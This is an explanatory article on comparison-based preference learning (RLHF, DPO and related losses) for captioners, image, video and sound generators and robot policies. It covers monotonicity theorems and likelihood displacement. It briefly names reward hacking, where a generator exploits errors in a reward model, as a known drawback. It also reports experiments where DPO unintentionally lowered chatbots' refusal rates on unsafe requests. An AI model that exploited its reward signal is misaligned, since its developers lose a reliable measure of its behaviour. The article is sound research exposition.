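# Preference learning beyond text: training captioners, image, video and sound generators, and control policies on comparisons

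## How models learn from comparisons

Comparison-based preference learning trains generative models, which produce text, images, sound or actions, on judgments that one output is better than another. An annotator picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and training shifts the model toward the kind of output that annotators pick. The better output is called preferred, and the other rejected; they are also called chosen and rejected, or winner and loser. The method is best known from chatbots, whose developers apply it after a first stage of training on large amounts of text. Researchers also apply it to models that caption images, to generators of images, video and sound, and to the policies that control robots. Some of its earliest uses were in video games and simulated robotics.

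Training a model on a preference should make the preferred output more likely, a property that *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) calls monotonicity. The paper proves that a wide class of methods has a weak form of it, in which the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It argues that the strong form, in which the preferred output's own probability does not fall, is unlikely to hold for language models. Outside text there is a more basic problem, because it is not obvious what the probability of an image or a robot's movement is, or how to compute it.

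### Choices and scores

Few people could paint a good picture or write a formula for one, but most can say which of two pictures they prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Comparisons also don't require annotators to share a scale, as scores do. One person may rate a picture 7 and another may rate it 5, though both would put it and a second picture in the same order. However, a comparison carries less information than a pair of scores because it leaves out how much better the preferred output is. Both kinds of feedback are still used. According to the literature review in *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025), most studies that train directly on human feedback use either ratings or comparisons.

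Training on choices requires a rule that ties them to some quantity the model can adjust. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952; Ernst Zermelo had treated the results of tournaments in a similar way in 1929. It gives every output a score $s$ and makes the chance that output $y$ beats output $z$ depend on the difference between their scores:

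$$P(y \text{ beats } z) = \sigma(s_y - s_z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one caption for a photograph scores 2.0 and another scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the model predicts that annotators will choose the first caption 82 times in 100 and the second 18 times. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, and equal scores always give 50%. Some disagreement among annotators is therefore consistent with the model, which predicts more of it when the scores are close.

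The choices are known but the scores are not, so training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimizing the loss $-\log \sigma(s_y - s_z)$, where $y$ is the preferred output, $z$ is the other one, and the logarithm is natural. If the annotator picks the first caption, as predicted, the loss is 0.20; if the annotator picks the second, it is 1.70. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a monograph on image-generating methods, shows that one training step changes the score difference in proportion to the gap between the choice and its predicted probability. The expected choice widens the difference by 0.18 times the step size, and the surprising choice narrows it by 0.82 times the step size.

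### Two routes to a better generator

Scores for past outputs do not by themselves make a generator produce better outputs in future. The older method uses a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers fit it to the annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. The generator then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Christiano and colleagues applied it to control tasks in 2017.

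The reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those that people compared. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the output, $r$ for the reward and $\pi$ for the generator's probabilities, the aim is to find the generator that maximizes

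$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the generator's outputs. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained generator and its probability under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list heavy computation and unstable training among the drawbacks of this approach. They also mention reward hacking, in which the generator exploits errors in the reward model, and mode collapse, in which it produces only a narrow range of outputs. Lai and colleagues add that every update needs fresh samples from the current generator, and that several large models must run at the same time.

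Direct preference optimization (DPO), the newer route, dispenses with both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the best generator is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible output, which makes it too expensive to estimate and the formula hard to use as it stands. But one can solve the formula for the reward:

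$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two outputs under the two copies of the generator, with $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

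$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Training adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average of this loss over all recorded pairs. Each of the two terms inside the bracket is an output's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the output is under the current generator than under the reference model. The difference between the two terms is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written as an implicit reward of this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the predicted choices nor the best generator.

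The implicit reward depends only on how much training has changed an output's probability from its value under the reference model. When training begins, the two copies are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted chance of each recorded choice is 50%. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a given difference in reward changes the probabilities. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the best generator produces the better one 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. Lai and colleagues accordingly associate a small $\beta$ with less diverse outputs and a greater danger of reward hacking, and a large one with cautious updates and limited gains.

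Each DPO update pushes the model toward the preferred output and away from the rejected one, and weights both pushes by how badly the implicit rewards misorder the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a language model degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO with the weight controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning did, and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

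The two methods share one objective, so with unlimited data and perfect optimization they should produce the same model. In practice, they use comparisons differently. DPO uses each recorded choice to adjust the probabilities of the two compared outputs directly. The older method uses the choice to train a reward model, then trains the generator on that model's scores for new outputs that nobody has compared. The choice therefore affects the probability of the annotator's preferred output less directly.

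### The general form

DPO has many relatives, and most differ from it only in detail. Bareilles and colleagues give a single loss that covers most of them:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \sum_{(x,y,z,c)} \ell\big(s_{y|x}(\theta) - s_{z|x}(\theta),\; c\big)$$

Here $x$ is the background for the annotator's judgment, $y$ and $z$ are the two alternatives, and $c$ is $+1$ if the annotator preferred $y$ and $-1$ if the annotator preferred $z$. $s_{y|x}(\theta)$ is the score that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives $y$ given $x$. The optional term $\mathcal{R}$ is a regularizer, which constrains the parameters independently of the data.

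The same form applies outside text, and only the score takes real work to adapt. For a chatbot, the background is the user's prompt and the alternatives are two replies. For a captioner, they are an image and two captions; for an image generator, a written prompt and two images; and for a robot, its current state and two courses of action.

Methods also differ in their choice of $\ell$. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma$ of the margin. SLiC uses a loss that drops to zero once the margin reaches 1, and IPO penalizes the squared distance between the margin and 1. Generalized Bradley-Terry models let $c$ take values between $-1$ and $+1$, so an annotator can report whether a preference is slight or clear, which a binary choice doesn't record.

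All these losses depend only on the margin. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the margin is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. If training instead halves the probability of the preferred output and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth, the margin is again $0.1 \times \log 4$. The loss is identical, although the preferred output has become less probable, an outcome known as likelihood displacement. Some methods add a term for the preferred output's own score or probability, and these fall outside the general form.

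### Three kinds of generator

How one obtains a score depends on how the generator works. Language models, and captioners built on them, emit tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a caption of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability about $-2.4$. This calculation is exact and takes little extra computation, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. The same is true of sound and image generators that emit discrete codes in sequence. With all these generators, one can apply the DPO loss as written and check directly whether training raised or lowered the probability of a preferred output.

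Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, have no such number ready to hand. They learn to undo a process of corruption. The noising step takes a clean training image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t\, x_0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ (here a number, not the sigmoid) depend on the noise level $t$. At a low level, the image might have a weight of 0.8 and the noise 0.6. At the highest level, almost nothing of the image is left. A network receives the mixture, the noise level and usually a text prompt, and predicts the added noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over noise levels and random draws of noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts. The coarse layout emerges before the fine detail. The original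 design typically needs about 1,000 steps.

Very many paths lead from noise to a given image, and the image's probability is the sum over all of them, which takes a lot of computation. Lai and colleagues describe an alternative that solves a differential equation along a single path, but this also takes a lot of computation, and training would have to repeat it for every pair. Training therefore uses the denoising loss instead. This is justified because a certain weighted sum of denoising errors, plus two other terms, is never smaller than the image's negative log-probability, so an image on which the model makes small errors has a guaranteed minimum probability. The diffusion version of DPO builds on this by scoring an image by how much lower its denoising loss is than under the reference model.

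Denoising loss is a looser substitute for an image's probability than it may appear. A bound on the probability can change when the probability does not, and the commonly used denoising loss drops the weights that made the sum a bound. A fall in a preferred image's denoising loss is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the image has become more probable.

Classifier-free guidance, a widely used technique for making images follow their prompts more closely, adds a further complication. During training, the developers replace the prompt with a blank at random, typically one time in ten, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

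$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

If the prediction for some pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance weight $\omega$ of 3 gives 1.1, which is beyond both. A weight of 1 leaves the prediction with the prompt unchanged. Higher weights make images more faithful to the prompt but usually less varied. The denoising loss does not depend on $\omega$, but the images people see usually come from the exaggerated predictions. Lai and colleagues show that guided sampling does not in general draw from the distribution its formula suggests. So evidence about an image's denoising loss is only indirect evidence about how often the image appears among guided samples, and vice versa.

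In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise that a diffusion model predicts. The velocity is the direction and speed at which a partly formed sample should move from noise to data, and its squared error replaces the squared error of the noise. Flow matching can start from distributions other than random noise, but when it starts from the usual Gaussian noise, it is essentially equivalent to a diffusion model.

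Policies, finally, choose actions. A policy takes the current state, such as a camera image or the positions of a robot's joints, and assigns a probability to each possible action. Annotators seldom judge a single action; they compare segments, which are short stretches of behavior made up of many states and actions. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, score a segment by adding up the log-probabilities of its actions:

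$$s = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \alpha \log \pi(a_t \,|\, s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the segment's action at time $t$, and $s_t$ is the state in which it occurs. The discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, gives later actions less weight, and the constant $\alpha$ has a similar role to $\beta$. The basic version has no reference model, so the score reflects how probable the actions are now, not how much more probable they have become. As with tokens, each term can be computed exactly. Even without the discount, their sum is not the log-probability of the segment, because the segment also depends on how the world responds to each action, which the policy does not determine.

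### Six uses beyond text

Bareilles and colleagues study monotonicity with language models in mind, but they list six works as uses of the same framework in other areas. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), by Youwei Liang and colleagues, is on generating images, and *PrefPaint* (2024), by Kendong Liu and colleagues, is on filling in missing parts of a picture. *SafeSora* (2024), by Juntao Dai and colleagues, is on video, and *SpeechAlign* (2024), by Dong Zhang and colleagues, is on speech. The other two are the method of Hejna and colleagues, for policy tuning, and *Enhancing Image Caption Generation Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), by Adarsh, Arun and Aravindh, for captioning.

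The six differ in how much they use pairwise comparisons. Hejna and colleagues train on pairs of segments throughout, and their loss depends only on the difference between two scores, as the general form requires. The captioning work uses no pairs. Adarsh and colleagues had people rate single captions on a scale from $-1$ to $+1$, trained a second network, called a critic, to imitate the ratings, and subtracted the critic's rating from an ordinary captioning loss. This method learns from human feedback, but it has no rejected output and no margin, so a theorem about margins does not apply to it.

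## When a comparison raises the preferred output and when it does not

Most preference losses depend only on the margin between the preferred and rejected outputs' scores, so reducing the loss does not guarantee that the preferred output's own score rises. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) give a two-parameter example in which it falls.

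### Three outputs and two parameters

A linear model describes each output with a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. It scores the output by multiplying each number by a corresponding parameter and adding the results. Fageot and colleagues use the embeddings $a = (1,0)$, $b = (2,0)$ and $c = (0,1)$. With parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the three scores are $\theta_1$, $2\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

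Suppose both parameters start at zero and an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. The margin is $\theta_1 - 2\theta_1 = -\theta_1$, so it widens only if $\theta_1$ falls. With the Bradley-Terry loss and a step size of 0.2, one training step takes $\theta_1$ to $-0.1$. The scores are then $-0.1$ for $a$, $-0.2$ for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The preferred output $a$ now scores higher than $b$, as intended, but its own score has fallen from 0 to $-0.1$.

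Many models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Here it gives $a$ a probability of 0.332, down from 0.333. The probability of $b$ falls to 0.301, and that of $c$ rises to 0.367, although $c$ was not in any comparison. The drop for $a$ is slight at first because the probability of $b$ falls much more, but it grows with further training. When $\theta_1$ reaches $-1$, the probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665.

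The problem arises because $a$ and $b$ depend on the same parameter, and $b$ depends on it more. Fageot and colleagues point out that a model this simple rules out nonlinearity as the root cause.

### Kinds of monotonicity

Whether the example violates monotonicity depends on what one measures. Bareilles and colleagues define several versions of the property, which differ in what must hold after training on a preference for $y$ over $z$:

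| Kind | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | The margin between $y$ and $z$ does not shrink | Holds: the margin grows from 0 to 0.1 |
| Individual-score | The score of $y$ does not fall, and that of $z$ does not rise | Fails: the score of $a$ falls to $-0.1$ |
| Individual-probability | The probability of $y$ does not fall, and that of $z$ does not rise | Fails: the probability of $a$ falls to 0.332 |
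| Fully pairwise | The score of $y$ does not fall relative to that of any other output | Fails: $c$ gains on $a$ |

Scores and probabilities can move in opposite directions. If $a$ and $b$ were the only possible outputs, the same step would raise the probability of $a$ from 0.5 to 0.525 while its score fell. In DPO, however, an output's implicit reward rises exactly when its probability rises, because the reference model is frozen. Bareilles and colleagues prove that fully pairwise monotonicity, the most demanding version, implies individual-probability monotonicity whenever the probabilities are a softmax of the scores.

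The definitions also differ in the size of the change to the data. A local guarantee covers tiny changes, such as adding a comparison that counts for only a small fraction of an ordinary one, while a global guarantee covers adding any number of whole comparisons. Some definitions concern the minimum of the loss, and contrast the model trained to completion with the comparison and without it. Others concern gradient descent, and contrast the model before and after one small step on that comparison alone. Experiments usually contrast a model before training with the same model after many steps on thousands of comparisons instead, so if the preferred output falls in such an experiment, this does not contradict a theorem about a single comparison.

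With graded comparisons, one must also specify the strength of the reported preference. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves that a scoring model trained on both comparisons and ratings is pairwise monotone. A new comparison leaves this model's margin unchanged only if its strength exactly matches the model's prediction. If the model predicts a preference of strength 0.8 for $y$ and the annotator reports 0.3, the margin shrinks even though the annotator preferred $y$. Bareilles and colleagues therefore consider either strengthening an existing comparison or adding an unequivocal one, which has the greatest strength allowed, as every binary choice does.

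### The margin theorem

The main theorem of Bareilles and colleagues establishes local pairwise monotonicity at a minimum $\theta^*$ of the loss, meaning that adding an unequivocal comparison with a small enough weight $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum to a point where the margin is larger. The theorem requires that scores vary smoothly with the parameters, that the loss and any regularizer be twice continuously differentiable, and that an unequivocal comparison always push the margin up, however large it already is. The loss must also curve upward in every direction around $\theta^*$, and at least one parameter must affect the margin there.

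The proof calculates how far the minimum moves. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin, which lists how much the margin changes with each parameter. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the original loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. The new comparison pushes the parameters along $g$, and the curvature of the old loss limits how far they go. By the implicit function theorem, the minimum shifts by approximately $\varepsilon\alpha H^{-1}g$, so that

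$$\text{new margin} - \text{old margin} \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\alpha\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, which under the Bradley-Terry loss equals 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. Upward curvature in every direction makes $H$ and its inverse positive definite, so $g^\top H^{-1} g$ is positive for any nonzero $g$.

The three-output example satisfies the theorem if one adds a regularizer, half the sum of the squared parameters. Without any comparisons, the minimum is at zero and $H$ is the identity matrix. Since $g = (-1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a comparison of weight 0.2 should widen the margin by about 0.1, and the exact figure is 0.095. The theorem therefore holds, but the score of the preferred output $a$ falls to $-0.095$ at the new minimum.

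The curvature assumption is strong for large networks, whose parameters can usually move in some directions without changing the loss. The DPO loss may not even have a minimum, because a model that can order every recorded pair correctly can always reduce the loss further by widening the margins. Developers also tend to stop training early. The assumption of a tiny weight is easier to defend because, as Bareilles and colleagues argue, one comparison among a great many is a small change. Their result for a single gradient step does not need the curvature assumption. A small step on one comparison widens its margin whenever $g$ is not zero, because the margin grows at the rate $\alpha\|g\|^2$.

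The margin also grows when an annotator strengthens an existing graded comparison, provided that the loss is a generalized Bradley-Terry loss on a continuous scale. The theorem's guarantee becomes global if the regularizer is strongly convex and the loss is convex in the parameters, as it typically is with linear scores. Adding any number of whole comparisons then never shrinks the margin. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the guarantee stays local for them.

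Some losses fall outside the theorem. Under IPO, even pairwise monotonicity can fail, because if the margin is already 1.5, another report that the annotator prefers $y$ lowers it toward IPO's target of 1. SLiC's loss never pushes the margin down, but the theorem excludes it because the loss has a kink at a margin of 1, where the second derivative does not exist. Bareilles and colleagues also place DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and SimPO outside the general form, since their losses do not depend on the margin alone.

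### The condition for a higher score

For one small gradient step, Bareilles and colleagues also derive what happens to the preferred output's own score:

$$\text{rate of change of } s_y \;=\; \alpha\left(\|\nabla s_y\|^2 - \nabla s_y \cdot \nabla s_z\right)$$

Here $\nabla s_y$ and $\nabla s_z$ are the gradients of the two scores. Their inner product is large when the parameter changes that raise one score also raise the other. The squared norm $\|\nabla s_y\|^2$ measures how much the step raises the score of $y$ directly, and the inner product measures how much lowering the score of $z$ also lowers that of $y$. The preferred score rises if the squared norm is larger than the inner product. In the example, the gradients are the embeddings, so the squared norm for $a$ is 1 and the inner product is 2. The difference of $-1$, times an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2, gives the fall of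 0.1.

The inner product equals the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The preferred score can therefore fall only if the rejected output has the longer gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions. When the preferred score falls, the rejected score falls by more. Both scores may rise when the preferred output has the longer gradient. A single step on one pair cannot lower the preferred score while raising the rejected one, since that would shrink the margin.

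*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives essentially the same condition for margin-based losses in general and calls the effect gradient entanglement. The effect becomes a concern when the inner product of the two log-probability gradients is large relative to their norms. The paper highlights the case where both probabilities rise, because the rejected response may be unsafe. The condition isn't specific to text, and one safeguard for image generators relies on it.

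The condition is most likely to fail when the two outputs are similar. If two replies share most of their words, nearly every parameter change that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, so the lift and the drag almost cancel, and the outcome depends on the small remaining difference between the gradients. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found such pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose between the replies of different language models. In one pair, both replies were the single word "Female." In another, both replies reported that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one added only that Dan was the protagonist. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, they found that the inner product of the two replies' gradients was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. A positive inner product means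 only that there is some drag, so the preferred reply would not necessarily become less likely in all of these pairs.

### Models with the strong guarantee

The one-step condition covers only a single pair. To guarantee individual-score monotonicity for every pair at a minimum of the loss, Bareilles and colleagues use a table with a row and a column for each possible output. Each entry records how far a push on one output's score moves another's, after allowing for the curvature of the loss. The guarantee holds if each diagonal entry is the largest in its row, so that no push on another output moves a score more than an equal push on its own. The example fails this condition because, with the regularizer above, the row for $a$ has 1 on the diagonal and 2 in the column for $b$.

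A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token replies, so the table is enormous, and a single larger entry anywhere in a row breaks the condition. Bareilles and colleagues conclude that individual-score monotonicity is highly unlikely to hold for language models. They show that their condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary, so they have judged monotonicity implausible without proving it impossible. Their conclusion also concerns a guarantee for all pairs; many individual preferred outputs still rise in practice.

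Bareilles and colleagues prove that generalized Bradley-Terry models satisfy the strongest form of the guarantee, global full pairwise monotonicity. A preferred output's score rises relative to all others, so the output becomes more probable under softmax. In these models, each output's score is an independent parameter, with a penalty that keeps scores near zero. Because no two outputs share a parameter, the inner product of their gradients is zero, and raising one score does not pull another up with it. However, such a model learns nothing about outputs that nobody has compared, which all keep a score of zero. This is a limitation for text and image generators, which constantly have to handle new outputs.

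Fageot and colleagues looked for models that generalize and are still monotone, and proved that a linear model is monotone if it uses what they call diffusion embeddings. The name refers to the diffusion of heat, not to the diffusion models that generate images. Each comparison acts like a heat pump that moves heat from the rejected output to the preferred one. The heat then spreads to similar outputs, but the preferred output never ends up colder than it started. Formally, let $X$ be the matrix of inner products between the embeddings. They are diffusion embeddings if, for every $\lambda > 0$, the inverse of $X + \lambda I$ has no positive entries off the diagonal and each of its diagonal entries exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row.

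A simple case is a model that scores a YouTube video by adding a score for its channel to a score for the video itself. A comparison pushes both scores up for the preferred video and down for the other. Videos from different channels share no parameter, so nothing offsets the increase. When both videos come from the same channel, the two pushes on the channel's score cancel, but the preferred video's own score still rises. The preferred video's total score therefore always rises, and the model can still estimate the score of an unrated video from others on its channel. In simulations, Fageot and colleagues found that this model needed far fewer comparisons than the plain generalized Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy.

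Such embeddings are rare unless someone designs them. Fageot and colleagues drew random embeddings for 2 to 15 outputs, with 1 to 15 numbers per output, and checked whether they met a somewhat broader condition that also ensures monotonicity. They often did when there were many numbers per output relative to the count of outputs, but seldom when the outputs far outnumbered the numbers describing each one. A language model is an extreme case of having too many outputs, since its possible replies vastly outnumber its parameters. That comparison is only suggestive, because a trained model's internal representations are neither random nor fixed.

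### What happens in language models

Bareilles and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned Llama models on UltraFeedback, at three sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded how the scores of the preferred and rejected replies changed at each training step. Both scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The base models violated monotonicity less often than the instruction-tuned ones, but this difference was not robust. The test shows that violations occur in ordinary training, but not how they affect the model's replies.

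Several earlier papers had reported that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both replies. Arka Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, linked the problem to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one reply into the other. Other proposed causes were long outputs, large datasets, limited model capacity and the training stage before DPO.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that none of these is needed. They named the effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it with one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. In every setting they report, the preferred answer's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was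 among the answers that gained probability. They call displacement catastrophic when probability shifts to a worse answer, as here, and benign when it shifts to answers as good as the preferred one. It was benign when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as the lowercase "yes".

The linear example can illustrate the catastrophic case. Suppose the first number in an embedding measures how strongly an answer denies the statement, with 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and $-1$ for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" lowers the first parameter, which lowers the scores of answers that deny the statement. After the same step to $-0.1$, the scores are $-0.1$, $-0.2$ and $0.1$. If all three answers were equally likely before, "No" falls from 0.333 to 0.320, and "Yes" rises to 0.391. In real models, Razin and colleagues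 trace the effect to the vectors that the last layer uses to represent tokens. Training moves the model along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected one's, and tokens whose vectors align with that difference gain most. When the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, subtracting their vectors removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point toward a token with the opposite meaning.

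For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. As a language model processes a reply, it computes a vector, or hidden embedding, at every token. Writing $h_y$ and $h_z$ for the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected reply, the measure is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = h_y \cdot h_z - \|h_y\|^2$$

This is drag minus lift, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a high value predicts that the preferred reply's log-probability will fall. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them freely, and it replaces coefficients that are mostly positive with 1. To test this approximation, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with CHES values that differed between groups. The preferred replies' log-probabilities rose in the groups with low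 values and fell further as the values increased. Edit distance did not predict the falls. Pairs with high values often had a rejected reply longer than the preferred one, which fits the one-step condition, since a longer reply tends to have a longer summed vector.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which one step on a single pair raised the preferred reply and lowered the rejected one. Displacement appeared only when they trained on many pairs at once, and they attribute it to the influence of other replies through shared parameters. These results are compatible with those of Razin and colleagues, since training on a single pair can raise or lower the preferred reply depending on the pair's gradients, and Razin and colleagues deliberately included answers that were close in meaning.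 Kim and colleagues also derive a rule that a reply should gain probability when the share of its comparisons that it won exceeds the share that the current model predicts. A reply that won 60% of its comparisons would lose probability if the model predicted 70%. But the formula behind this rule includes only a reply's effect on itself, and leaves out the influence of other replies.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both already refused most of them. For each unsafe request, the researchers generated two replies and marked a refusal as better than an answer. When both replies refused or both answered, they used a reward model to choose between them. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. DPO training instead lowered Gemma's refusal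 rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on unseen requests fell similarly.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES values reversed the result, making the models refuse more than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rates again. The setup was unusually prone to displacement because its comparisons were between the models' own similar refusals. DPO has improved instruction following in many other models, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless there.

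### Losses that protect the preferred output

Instead of removing pairs, one can change the loss. DPO-Positive, the method that Pal and colleagues propose in *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred output is less probable than under the reference model:

$$\lambda \,\max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}\right)$$

The penalty is inside the sigmoid and, like the log-ratios there, is multiplied by $\beta$. It has no effect unless the preferred output falls below its starting probability. When that happens, the preferred output's log-ratio and the lift in the one-step condition are both multiplied by $1+\lambda$. Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift instead reduces the drag by multiplying the rejected output's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. With a large enough $\lambda$ or a small enough $f$, a step on one pair raises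 the preferred output, but neither method rules out interference from other pairs.

Protecting the preferred output's score can reduce the margin. In the example with scores $\theta_1$ and $2\theta_1$, DPO-Shift raises the score of $a$ only if $f$ is below 0.5. But raising $\theta_1$ raises the score of $b$ twice as fast, so the model ends up scoring the rejected output higher. No loss can both raise $a$ and keep it ahead of $b$, because both scores depend on the same parameter. Real models have more parameters and are less constrained, but Yang and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for one training step and recommend an $f$ close to 1. On UltraFeedback, they calculated that the margin would grow less than under DPO for 81.7% of test pairs.

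Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several losses on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, using 5,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. Their own method also reduces the weight of the rejected reply, but only after that reply has become very improbable. The aim is to prevent squeezing, in which pushing an already improbable reply further down moves probability to whatever the model already considers most likely. The table gives the changes they measured, in natural-log units:

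| Loss | Margin | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes a reply about 150,000 times less probable. DPO and DPO-Shift produced the largest margins but also the largest falls in the log-probability of preferred replies, so a large margin does not show that training made those replies more probable. IPO, whose loss does not reward a margin beyond its target, left their log-probability almost unchanged. Cal-DPO, which steers implicit rewards toward fixed values, raised it slightly. These results come from one small model, and DPO-Shift might do better with a lower $f$.

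In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is one of the $f$-divergences. Each $f$-divergence applies a function $f$ (unrelated to the multiplier in DPO-Shift) to the ratio $t$ of an output's new probability to its reference probability, and averages the results over the reference model's outputs. They show that DPO's loss can also be derived from a different optimization problem, in which the penalty covers only the outputs that appear in the comparisons. The penalty on a compared output is then smallest at the ratio where $f$ is lowest. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some output outside the data has at least as high a reward as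 the compared ones, the optimal solution lowers the probability of every compared output, preferred or rejected, to 37% of its reference value or less.

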